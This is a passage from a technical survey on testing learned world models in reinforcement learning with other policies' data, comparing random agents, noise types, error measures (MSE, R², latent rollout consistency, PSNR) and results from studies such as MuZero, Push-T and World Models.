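The corridor walker drew a new action at every step, with equal probabilities. If it instead repeats each draw ten times, it moves in strides of ten cells and needs $10 \times 11 = 110$ strides to reach cell 100, or 1,100 steps instead of 10,100. It still takes both actions in every cell it passes through, but it changes direction only in every tenth cell. A test with this agent would therefore contain few of the quick reversals that might confuse a model with a memory.

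For continuous actions, such as joint torques, the simplest choice is independent Gaussian noise. A common alternative is Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts instead of jumping. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \theta\,(\mu - \varepsilon_t)\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\omega_t$$

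Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise at step $t$, and $\omega_t$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The parameter $\theta$ sets how strongly the noise returns to its mean $\mu$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes. Once the process has settled, successive values have a correlation of $1 - \theta\,\Delta t$, so the noise stays correlated over about $1/(\theta\,\Delta t)$ steps. With $\theta = 0.15$, that is about 7 steps if $\Delta t = 1$, but about 670 if $\Delta t = 0.01$, the value that Hollenstein and colleagues use. Reproducing a random agent that uses this noise therefore requires $\Delta t$ as well as $\theta$ and $\sigma$.

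Some researchers describe such noise by its "colour". *DEP-RL* (2022) defines coloured noise as noise whose power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^{\beta}$, with $\beta = 0$ for white noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. Higher values of $\beta$ put more of the power into slow movements, so a random walk changes direction less often and travels further, as *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) illustrates with simulated paths.

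But smoother noise is partly predictable from the state. Each push resembles the last few pushes, so it is correlated with the movement they caused. If the cart's random agent uses Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise with $\theta = 0.15$ and $\Delta t = 1$, the correlation between position and push is about 0.58 in the long run. With $\Delta t = 0.01$ it is 0.99, and the data lie close to a single line, as the task agent's data do. The two lines are different, so a model that ignores the push would still fail the test, but the random data would cover little more of the plane of states and actions than the task agent's data. Independent noise gives a correlation of zero but moves the cart less far.

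Hollenstein and colleagues found that larger noise scales generally increase coverage of the state space. But at very large scales, most draws fall outside the allowed range and are clipped to the minimum or maximum action, so the random agent rarely tests gentle actions.

A random agent's reward is a poor guide to what it has covered. In Hollenstein and colleagues' Mountain Car example, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to swing back and forth to gain speed. Two random agents, one with Gaussian and one with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, earned almost the same average return, −30.2 and −30.4. But when agents used these two kinds of noise to explore, only those with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise learned the task.

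The most direct way to extend a random agent's reach is to start episodes in random states. In the corridor, 1,000 episodes from random cells would test both actions hundreds of times in almost every cell. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start their episodes at random angles with almost no velocity. Their noise has $\theta = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.35$, with occasional bursts of higher energy to reach high speeds. For the pole on a cart, they add a controller that keeps the cart away from the ends of its rail, so the actions near the ends depend on the state and the agent is not strictly random.

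Random starts usually require a simulator that can place the system in any chosen state. They can also include states that no agent would reach from the normal start. Errors in those states may not matter for anything the model will be used for.

### Separating unfamiliar states from unfamiliar actions

A random agent's rollouts differ from the task agent's in both states and actions, so a high error on them does not show which of the two the model handles badly. In principle, a researcher can separate them by taking states from each agent's rollouts and trying both agents' actions in each state. The design below is a way to reason about the problem, not an established protocol.

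| | Next action from the task agent | Next action drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| **States from the task agent's rollouts** | ordinary own-policy test | unfamiliar actions only |
| **States from random rollouts** | unfamiliar states only | ordinary random-agent test |

For each sampled state, the researcher resets the simulator to that state, carries out the action and records the true next state. The model predicts the next state from the same state and action, and from the preceding history if it uses one. The action gap is the rise in error from left to right in the top row, and the state gap is the rise from top to bottom in the left column.

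The corridor model that predicts a step to the right for every action is always correct with the task agent's actions, wherever the states come from. With random actions it is wrong half the time in both rows, so it has an action gap but no state gap. The crude car model, which predicts almost the same distance on the road and on rocks, would have a state gap but no action gap if both agents used the same throttle.

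The two gaps need not add up to the whole difference. Consider the cart model that ignores the push ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0$). Suppose the task agent keeps the cart close to its target, so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 0.1$. Independent random pushes with variance 1 spread the cart more widely, to $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1.32$. The mean squared errors are then:

| | Task agent's push | Random push |
|---|---|---|
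| **Task agent's positions** | 0 | 0.27 |
| **Random agent's positions** | 0 | 0.46 |

The ordinary random-agent test would give 0.46. Unfamiliar actions alone account for 0.27 of that, and unfamiliar positions alone account for none. The remaining 0.19 appears only when both are unfamiliar.

Without exact resets, one agent can act for a while before the other takes over. Only the first step after the switch belongs cleanly to one cell of the table, because the new agent's actions also affect the states after that. An open-loop test has the same problem because after several random actions, the states are no longer those of the task agent.

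Several published tests correspond roughly to the top row. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) sampled states from MuZero's own policy and evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length from each one. The sequences were eight actions long in a pole-balancing task and four in a lunar-landing game and the Atari game Breakout. The study compared the discounted reward that the model predicted for each sequence with the true one, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. This method covers all short departures from the agent's habits, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

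Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, change the action slightly at a state on a trained agent's path. They then compare $\Delta$, the resulting change in the true outcome, with $\hat\Delta$, the change the model predicts:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores actions scores 1. Any error that is the same with and without the change cancels out. For one step of the cart, the score is $|b - 0.5|/0.5$ and does not depend on $a$, so it isolates the effect of the push. The test needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state.

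Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoid resets in *AnyGoal* by swapping actions only in the model's input and measuring how much its prediction changes. This detects models whose predictions depend little on the action, but they point out that it measures sensitivity, not accuracy. The cart model with $b = -0.5$ responds to a change in the push exactly as strongly as the true system, but in the wrong direction.

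### Squared error and R²

The most common measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, in the squared units of whatever the model predicts. A difference in error between two datasets may partly reflect how far things move in each, because a pole that hardly moves is easy to predict with a small error. For this reason, He et al. warn that one cannot directly compare errors measured on different distributions of states.

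$R^2$ adjusts for the spread of the data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true outcomes}}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative score is worse than that. Because $R^2$ divides the squared error by the variance of the data, it can make a model look poor on narrow data even when its absolute errors are no larger there than elsewhere. If a model's mean squared error is 0.01 everywhere, its $R^2$ is 0.99 on data with a variance of 1, 0.75 with a variance of 0.04, and −1 with a variance of 0.005. A skilled agent that holds a pole upright produces such narrow data.

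The two measures can even rank the datasets in opposite order, as in this invented case for the angle of a pole.

| | Task agent's data | Random agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true angle | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Model's mean squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Model's $R^2$ | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Mean squared error of predicting no change | 0.008 | 1.00 |

The model's squared error is four times as high on the random agent's data, but its $R^2$ is better there. Squared error is more useful for judging whether predictions are close enough to keep the pole from falling, and $R^2$ for judging how much of the variation the model explains. Dividing both errors by the same variance removes the units without changing their ratio. It is safest to report the error and the variance separately.

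The last row is a baseline that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call persistence, which always predicts that nothing changes. On the random agent's data, the model's error is 25 times smaller than the baseline's. On the task agent's data, the model does slightly worse than the baseline, even though its $R^2$ is 0.75.

### Errors in latent space

Because all three of the models they tested predict latent states, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. The model encodes the first observation and predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, reaching a latent state $\hat z_H$. It also processes the real observations up to step $H$, which gives a latent state $z_H$. LRC compares the two over all episodes:

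$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

The score is the average $R^2$ across latent coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's variance. This equals 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total variance. DreamerV3 predicts probabilities, so its score compares the average of 500 sampled futures with the true outcome.

LRC is a form of $R^2$, so it has the same problem with narrow data. The variance it uses is the spread between episodes at the same step. If a good controller brings every episode to the same upright pose by step 30, that spread shrinks, and LRC can fall even if the prediction error does not increase.

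LRC also uses the model's own encoding as the ground truth. An encoder trained on the task agent's data might map an unfamiliar scene to the latent state of a familiar one. If the model predicts the same wrong state, the score is high. In the extreme case, an encoder keeps so little information that its latent states are trivial to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train small networks, called probes, to recover positions and velocities from the latent states.

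They use the same probes to translate the predictions into physical quantities and measure their accuracy. Across models and environments, LRC had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this physical accuracy, compared with 0.78 for cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and 0.71 in absolute value for plain distance. The physical measure also has a weakness, because the probes were trained on encoded observations, whereas the model's predictions may drift into latent states that no observation produces.

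Raw errors from different latent spaces can't be compared directly because they have no common unit. If TD-MPC2 had a latent error of 0.2 and LeWorldModel had one of 0.3, we couldn't tell from those numbers which model was more accurate. It is safer to compare one frozen model's errors on two datasets, provided that its encoder works on both.

### Errors in images

For models that generate video, the usual measures compare predicted and real frames. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* applies two of them to predictions several steps ahead on held-out recordings. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic form of the mean squared error, equal to $-10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$ decibels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.

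Such averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a black frame of 64 × 64 pixels contains a white ball of four pixels, and the model draws the ball in the wrong place. Eight pixels are completely wrong, and the PSNR is about 27 decibels. A prediction with the ball in the right place but every pixel off by 0.05 scores lower, at about 26 decibels.

Bateman and colleagues therefore separately score the image region that contains the robot's hand. They measure the share of pixels in that region that the model predicts to within 10% of the full range. In their block-pushing experiments, the ranking of training data sources depended on whether they scored the hand, the block or the whole image.

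### Unavoidable error

When an environment is itself random, even a perfect model has some squared error. Suppose wind moves a car unpredictably, with a variance of 0.01 on the road and 0.09 on open ground. A perfect model's average squared error is then five times larger for a random driver who spends half the time off the road than for a skilled driver who never leaves it. This difference comes entirely from the wind. If the environment can be reset exactly, a tester can repeat the same action from the same state many times, estimate the variance of the outcomes and subtract it from the model's squared error.

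Without resets, a reference model can help separate a world model's weaknesses from differences in how hard the data is to predict. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) divides each mean absolute error by the error of the same model without pre-training, which removes some of the differences in difficulty. For the random-agent test, a model trained on plenty of data from both agents could also serve as a reference. If it also does worse on the random agent's rollouts, part of the tested model's gap between the two agents comes from those rollouts being harder to predict.

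Bateman and colleagues measure how much a model's error grows when it isn't given the agent's action and must average its predictions over the actions the test policy might take. The same unavoidable noise is present in both cases, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. The difference shows how much being given the action improves the model's predictions, but not whether those predictions are accurate overall.

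### Other sources of test data

If an environment is small enough, researchers can check the model's prediction for every action in every state, so they don't need to choose an agent. Bateman and colleagues did this for five random layouts of Four Rooms, a grid world with six actions. They could not do it for Push-T, so they used rollouts from a weak policy trained to imitate demonstrations, an agent trained to push the block away from its usual target, and a mixture that switched between the two.

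Those agents do things that random noise would hardly ever produce, such as pushing a block steadily in the wrong direction. Nam and colleagues similarly test models trained on block-pushing on a task where the agent has to avoid the block. They check that the positions and actions individually lie within the range of the training data, and that only their combinations are rare. A random agent offers no such control, because it may take an unfamiliar action in a familiar state and reach an entirely new state at the next step.

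A milder test is to add noise to a policy that already works. *WorldGym* (2025) does this with Gaussian noise and OpenVLA, a trained robot-control policy that supplied part of the world model's training data. Raising the noise in stages can show how quickly predictions get worse as behaviour moves away from that data, and the robot still gets far enough into the task to touch and lift things. Policies from earlier or later in the same agent's training, which He and colleagues used, also differ by degrees and are closer to what the agent will do next. Human play, which Hansen and Wang included among their test data, adds deliberate behaviour outside the task, but it costs more to collect and people's habits also limit what it covers.

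Models tend to score better on test data that resemble their training data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) measured image errors on the rollouts of a uniformly random agent, and attributes the lower errors of models trained on random data partly to that choice. Testing on an agent's own rollouts likewise favours models trained on that agent's data. Chen and colleagues measured their models' errors only on the paths that each agent took at test time, which is reasonable if the model will be used only by that agent. If a model has to evaluate new policies, the most relevant test data come from similar policies, and a random agent is a substitute when the new policies aren't yet known.

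## What have tests on other policies' data found?

Most published tests find that a world model predicts less well on data from a policy other than the one that supplied its training data. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on their own rollouts and on a random agent's, and found the random data no harder to predict. The studies differ in their measures, their starting states and how much old experience their agents kept, which may explain some of the disagreement.

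### People playing inside a learned Atari game

Chiappa and colleagues ran an early test with people as the other policy. They trained simulators of ten Atari games on five million frames from DQN, an agent that learns to play from the screen. They then gave each simulator the recorded actions from another million DQN frames and compared its predictions with the recording up to 200 steps ahead. For three of the games, a person also played inside the simulator, which generated every frame in response to the player's actions.

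The three games were Breakout, Freeway and Pong, where single actions have simple effects. Chiappa and colleagues did not expect a simulator to handle deliberate action sequences that DQN never produced, such as walking up and down the alley in Bowling, but it often handled them well in the simpler games. When one person played Pong for 500 steps, the simulator updated the score correctly as the opponent won five points and the player won two.

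Some of the simulators had learned to predict only from their own earlier predictions. These generally had the best long-term accuracy on DQN's data, but they were more likely to fail when a person playing in them reached a state missing from the training data. People could play longer in simulators whose training had mixed real frames with predicted ones. Chiappa and colleagues took this as a sign that models with higher long-term accuracy are at greater risk of overfitting to the training policy. If so, choosing a model by its accuracy on own-policy data could lead to higher error on other policies' data.

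Only the policy changed, because the environment's rules stayed the same, but the evidence is limited. Chiappa and colleagues did not report how long people could play under each training scheme. No real game runs alongside the simulated one either, so an observer can judge only whether the simulated game stays playable and plausible.

In Breakout, the simulators that had trained only on their own predictions almost always failed to draw the ball. They still had the lowest long-term pixel error, because a frame without a ball is closer to the real frame than one with the ball in the wrong place. Despite this low error, a simulator that omits the ball can't be used to play Breakout for long, whichever policy supplied its training data.

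*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) measured how a model's loss changes as the policy gradually changes. The model was trained on one policy's data, then tested on each intermediate policy as the policy continued to improve. The loss rose as the new policy diverged from the old one. With more training data, the loss started lower and rose less steeply. More data from the same policy can therefore reduce error on other policies, at least for policies that are not too different, because the network generalizes better.

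### MuZero's predictions for unlikely actions

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 to play Breakout. MuZero predicts rewards rather than observations, so they measured errors in reward. For a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, let $r_{t+k}$ be the true reward after $k$ further steps and $\hat r_{t+k}$ the model's prediction. The value prediction error is

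$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

The score for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy might produce. This measure is lenient because an overestimate for one sequence can cancel an underestimate for another.

They first applied it to each agent's own policy, for up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, which is how far MuZero predicts ahead in training. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with their length, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their data.

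To evaluate the model on other policies' data, He and colleagues used the test from the previous section, which tries every short action sequence from states the agent visits. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 sequences of eight actions to try from each state. In all three environments and throughout training, the model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This trend seemed to become clearer as training went on, which He and colleagues tentatively attribute to the agent's behaviour becoming more predictable.

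Because the starting states all come from the agent's own rollouts, the rise in error is due to the actions and what they lead to. Some of the rise may still reflect how hard the outcomes are to predict. In the standard Cart Pole task, the agent earns the same reward at every step until the pole falls. The action sequences that a good agent prefers keep the pole up, so they all earn the same total reward, which a model can predict easily. If a sequence drops the pole, the model has to predict when it will fall. A reference model like the one described in the previous section could measure this part of the error.

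Many of these sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues also tested models on policies from other stages of the same agent's training. They took the model from one stage, sampled states the agent visited at that stage, and used the model to evaluate the agent's policy from every stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. When they extended the predictions to 50 steps in every environment, the errors grew much larger and the mismatch between stages increased.

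The errors about later policies matter because an agent plans in order to find a better policy than its current one. If its model doesn't predict higher returns for a better policy, searching longer in that model won't help.

### How the search avoids the model's weak spots

A MuZero agent can play well despite these errors, because its search rarely reaches the actions that the model gets wrong. At each node $z$ of the search tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

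$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the average value the search has found for action $a$ so far, $N(z,a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$, and $c$ is about 1.25. The policy prior $\pi_\theta(a\mid z)$ is a network's estimate of how likely the agent is to choose $a$. The second term is a bonus, proportional to the prior, for actions the search has rarely tried.

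Suppose there are two actions, and the search has tried action 1 49 times and action 2 never. If the prior gives action 2 a probability of 1%, its bonus is $1.25 \times 0.01 \times 7$, or about 0.09. Action 1's bonus is 0.17, so the bonuses do little to favor switching. With a uniform prior, the bonuses would be 4.4 for action 2 and 0.09 for action 1, and the search would almost certainly try action 2 next.

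He et al. compared the two priors directly. They estimated each new node's value by playing random moves inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model rather than on MuZero's value network. They also ran the same searches with the environment's true rules.

With a uniform prior, planning in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than planning with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With MuZero's own prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model did better in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander than following the prior without search, but the improvement was small compared with that from planning with the true rules. In Breakout, there was no improvement.

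In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, MuZero's policy prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions than a uniform prior did, and the model's value errors on the simulated paths were smaller. A test that measures errors only along the paths MuZero searches would therefore overstate the model's accuracy for other actions.

### Push-T with random starts and goals

Maes and colleagues tested models that had learned from expert demonstrations of Push-T, the block-pushing task. The models were LeWorldModel and PLDM, which learn their own latent states from images, and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a fixed, pre-trained image network. A planner using each model had 50 steps to get from a starting state to a goal. The start and the goal came from the same recorded rollout, 25 steps apart, so the goal was always reachable.

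Changing the source of the recorded rollouts can separate the effect of the policy from that of appearance. In the last column below, the rollouts still come from the random agent, but only one thing changes colour at a time: the arm's tip, the block, the target or the background.

| Model | Success with expert rollouts | With random rollouts | With random rollouts and one colour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
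| LeWorldModel | 94% | 50.8% | 6–22% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% | 6–18% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% | 10–20% |

Changing the policy lowered LeWorldModel's score by 43 percentage points, PLDM's by 27 and DINO-WM's by 72. The first column rests on only 50 trajectories per model, but sampling error of about six points can't account for even the smallest of these drops. Changing a colour then lowered the scores of LeWorldModel and PLDM by roughly another 30 to 45 points, while DINO-WM's was already too low to fall much further. For LeWorldModel and PLDM, the total drop from the first column to the last therefore reflects changes in both behaviour and appearance. Maes and colleagues also varied sizes and shapes, but those changes are not purely visual because they can affect how the arm and the block collide.

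The middle column does not isolate cross-policy error, because the random agent supplies only the start and the goal, and the planner chooses the actions in between. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. An expert usually moves the block a useful distance in 25 steps, while a random agent may hardly touch it or leave it somewhere awkward. Planning with the true simulator on the same start-goal pairs would show how much difficulty affects the results.

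Maes and colleagues also measured prediction error for LeWorldModel and PLDM on the four sets of rollouts listed in the previous section, with 256 trajectories from each. Errors were larger on sets further from the training data. But within each set, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a trajectory's prediction error poorly predicted whether the plan would work. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, are the main cause of failure.

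The overlap may also arise because a planner ranks candidate action sequences, and an error that is the same for all of them does not change the ranking. A small mistake about whether the arm touches the block, however, can ruin a plan while barely affecting the average error over the whole latent state. On either reading, a high average error on random rollouts is a warning about the model as a whole but does not identify which plans will fail.

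### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

Nam and colleagues test models on familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar combinations. They made eight new tasks from four existing ones, including Push-T and a peg-insertion task, by changing only the agent's goal. One of their familiarity checks required at least 95% of the new samples to exceed a density threshold that 99% of the original samples exceeded.

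Where the training policy nearly always takes the same action, a model can learn what usually happens next and ignore its action input, as one of the cart models did. In Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues found that a model trained on expert Push-T rollouts was less sensitive to its action input in such regions. The same model failed on a task where the agent must avoid the block, even though that requires only ordinary 2D movement.

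Tests of five image-based models found failures in every architecture family. Three predictors that received the true state instead of an image also got worse on the new tasks, both in prediction and in planning, so at least part of the failure lies in the learned dynamics rather than in image encoding. These results are probably the cleanest recent evidence that a change of behaviour alone can cause errors, although the models learned only from expert data, which lacks the clumsy early attempts found in a learning agent's replay buffer.

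Adding random actions to the expert's behaviour during data collection seems to make world models more accurate on other policies' data. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied tasks in which two to four agents have to coordinate, for example by giving way to each other. During data collection, each agent acted at random with probability $\sigma$ and otherwise followed the expert policy. Ghosh et al. tested the resulting world models on random behaviour, a biased version of the expert's behaviour and adversarial behaviour. As $\sigma$ grew, the error under adversarial policies fell by up to a factor of about 100.

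Ghosh and colleagues also gave some models an estimated graph of which variables cause which. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions on other policies' data, but only because both improved as $\sigma$ increased. At a fixed $\sigma$, the correlation disappeared. When the whole environment was observable, a model without a graph predicted the same data just as well, but the graph did help when agents could see only part of the environment.

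*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two copies of a robot world model trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations but different policy rollouts. One copy received 1,000 rollouts from an early version of a robot policy, whose behavior was more varied, and the other received 1,000 from the final version. Both used the same frozen image encoder, so differences in learned vision could not affect the result. The copy trained on the more varied rollouts had lower error on held-out data at every prediction length in both tasks. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result with DreamerV3. Training only on the later, more skilled half of another agent's replay buffer gave a much higher model loss on the paths that the new agent took.

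### Own-policy data that were no easier

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran the most direct comparison between own-policy and random data. Their main results came from random rollouts. To check whether the low scores reflected a mismatch between those rollouts and the states each agent normally visits, they repeated the tests on rollouts from each model's own controller. They tested three models in three environments, with either images or true states as input, for a total of 18 combinations with four training runs each.

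Latent rollout consistency (LRC, the $R^2$ between predicted and actual latent states) was equal or lower on the own-policy data in 17 of the 18 combinations, including all 12 that involve DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, the two agents that had trained on their own experience. Under a simple account of distribution shift, LRC should have been higher on the own-policy data.

The exception was LeWorldModel with images on Reacher, the two-jointed arm. Its LRC collapsed within a few steps on random data but levelled off near 0.7 on its own rollouts. LeWorldModel had trained on rollouts from that same random agent and from an expert, a trained TD-MPC2 agent, so a lack of random training data can't explain the gap. Its own-policy rollouts came from neither agent, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added a separate planner to choose its actions. The random rollouts were therefore the more familiar data for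 LeWorldModel, and its results are weak evidence about how models perform on random behaviour that was absent from their training.

The comparison also shows that an agent can earn a high reward with inaccurate predictions. When working from images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 reached high rewards even though their LRC at 30 steps was low on both kinds of data. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with only the latent dynamics of trained TD-MPC2 models, leaving out the networks that predict reward and value or propose actions. The maximum return was about 1,000.

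| Task | Dynamics learned from true states | Dynamics learned from images |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | about 900 | about 550 |
| Pole on a cart | about 900 | about 400 |
| Reacher | about 950 | about 950 |

The two swing-up tasks required planning at least 20 steps ahead, and the image-based predictions drifted over that many steps. Reacher required planning only one step ahead. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the return after that, so it can do well with a model that is accurate for only a few steps.

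Reward and LRC at 30 steps were also uncorrelated across tasks (a rank correlation of −0.11) in a much larger TD-MPC2 model, which has 317 million parameters and was trained on 30 control tasks. In most of the tasks with a walking robot, reward was nearly the highest possible but LRC was close to zero. The test rollouts came from the replay buffers that had supplied the model's training data, so the test involved no change of policy. A poor score on random rollouts is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift unless the same model does better on its own data.

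### Possible reasons for the missing gap

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not try to explain why own-policy data were no easier, so the explanations below are inferences from their methods and from other studies.

LRC may hide the gap because it is an $R^2$, which depends on the variance of the data as well as the squared error. In the previous section's invented pole example, a model had a larger squared error on random data but a better $R^2$ there, because the task agent's data varied much less. The same could be true here. Equal scores on both datasets would mean the squared error is smaller on whichever dataset has less variance. Translating the predictions into positions and velocities does not avoid the problem, because the physical score is also an $R^2$.

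Whether the own-policy data had less variance depends largely on where the episodes started. The random agent's episodes began at angles drawn from the whole circle. In the standard version of the cart task, the pole starts almost straight down. If the own-policy episodes began that way, they would have been very similar at first, because a good controller acts much the same way each time from the same starting point. The predictions cover only the first 30 steps of each episode, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time, which is too short for a complete swing-up. Similar starts would therefore matter more than the similar upright poses after the swing-up. Reporting the squared errors and variances separately, from matched starting states, would settle this.

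Another possibility is that the task itself involves motion that is hard to predict. Swinging up a pole takes speed, and in the cart task the models' errors were larger at high velocities. But the random agent also moved fast during its bursts of high energy, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used in 75% of the cart episodes and 40% of those in the other two environments, so it is unclear whether the trained agents moved faster. Comparing errors at equal velocities would test this explanation.

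The main difficulty for the image-based models may be estimating velocities, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving and the model has to work it out from several frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 the true velocities in the cart task, its LRC at ten steps rose from 0.30 to 0.81. This difficulty may have little to do with the policy. Errors in velocity would affect both datasets and could hide a smaller effect of the policy. The explanation is incomplete, because the same change did not help DreamerV3, and the models given true states also showed no gap in the expected direction.

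The replay buffers may be the main reason random data were no harder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 for up to a million steps, and buffers of the usual size would still hold the first, nearly random steps at the end of training. In systems with only one or two moving parts, those steps may be enough for the model to learn how the whole system responds, so random test data would not be very new to it. This would not explain why random data were sometimes easier.

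A finding by Wang and colleagues may help with that second part. As the first section described, their model had a higher error on fresh data from the current policy than on the full mixture in its buffer. When they paused at several points to train the model to convergence on the existing buffer, its error on new data from the agent did not clearly fall. So a model can fit its whole buffer well and still be less accurate on what its own agent does next, and ending training too early does not fully explain the difference.

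The buffers might also explain part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, whose MuZero agents kept only their latest 500 games in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. By the end of training, those agents had probably discarded most of their clumsy early play, and their models made larger errors on actions the agents no longer took. But the two studies also differ in what the models predict, how error is measured, and whether the test starts from states the agent visits. One could measure the buffer's contribution by training the same agent's model with and without the early steps, then comparing the two versions on the same random rollouts.

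## Does training on random data give a better model?

In most direct comparisons, training a world model on random data alone gave worse results on purposeful behaviour than training on data that included some skilled play, probably because random agents seldom reach the situations in which skilled agents spend their time. For some simple tasks, though, a model trained only on random rollouts works for every policy. Some models trained on an agent's replay buffer predict a random agent's rollouts well, perhaps partly because the buffer includes the agent's early, near-random steps.

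### Ten thousand random rollouts

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts. A compressor turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor with a memory forecasts the next list from the current one and the action. These two networks are the world model. A very small controller uses the compressed image and the predictor's memory to choose actions. For each of two games, they trained the world model entirely on 10,000 rollouts of an agent that acted at random.

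Random data are easy to collect because nobody has to train a skilled agent first. *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the results, describes 64 parallel jobs that each record 200 random episodes of a shooting game. Collecting them all takes a few hours on one rented machine.

The other game was a top-down car race with a new track in every episode. The agent averaged 906 over 100 tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. When the controller received only the compressed image, without the predictor's memory, it scored 632. The predictor had learned only from random driving, but its memory was still useful to a skilled driver. This was an easy test of the model because the controller learned to drive in the real game. It never had to rely on a simulated future, and it could learn to give little weight to unreliable features.

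The shooting game, Take Cover, was a harder test. The agent dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model, and in the real game it survived for 1,092 steps on average, against 210 for a random agent and a target of 750. They had to make the model's predictions more random than usual, because otherwise the controller learned tricks that worked only inside the model.

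Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the success of random data to the simplicity of the tasks. Take Cover suits a random agent especially well because the fireballs come to the agent whatever it does, and walls on both sides keep it within a small area. Random episodes last about 210 steps, so 10,000 of them contain about two million steps and nearly 10,000 deaths. A skilled agent survives longer, but it stays within the area a random agent could reach.

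These experiments show that random data can be enough, but not that they are better, because Ha and Schmidhuber did not train a second model on skilled play for comparison.

### When one batch is not enough

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked in 2018 whether the method would be hard to apply in complicated environments where a random policy always fails. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same concern. In a difficult environment, they note, some parts become available only after the agent has learned to find its way there. For such tasks they proposed a loop:

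1. Start with an untrained model and controller.
2. Act in the real environment and save the observations and actions.
3. Train the model on the saved data, and train the controller inside the model.
4. If the agent can't yet do the task, go back to step 2 with the new controller.

Their own experiments went through this loop once. They also suggested rewarding the agent for finding places where the model predicts badly.

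*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced PlaNet, a predecessor of DreamerV3 that has no policy network and chooses each action by searching for good action sequences in its model. The paper compared two versions, one that collected new episodes with this planner as it learned and one that collected them with random actions. Both used the same model design and planner, so the data could affect the scores only through what the model had learned.

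Collecting data with the planner gave higher scores than collecting it at random on all six control tasks. It was necessary for three of them: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger, and walking. The walking robot has to stand up before it can take a step, and random joint movements are unlikely to get it upright, so random data would contain a lot of falling and lying on the ground but hardly any walking. Random data were less of a handicap in the other three tasks, which were reaching with a two-jointed arm, running, and catching a ball in a cup. The comparison measured reward rather than prediction error, so it doesn't show which predictions were wrong.

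### Two models of DOOM

Valevski and colleagues compared predictions more directly with GameNGen, their neural simulation of DOOM. They trained two models for 700,000 steps each, one on recordings of their game-playing agent and the other on recordings of an agent that chose among the possible actions with equal probability. They then tested both models' predictions on 2,048 recordings of people playing five levels of the game, so neither model was tested on the policy that had supplied its training data.

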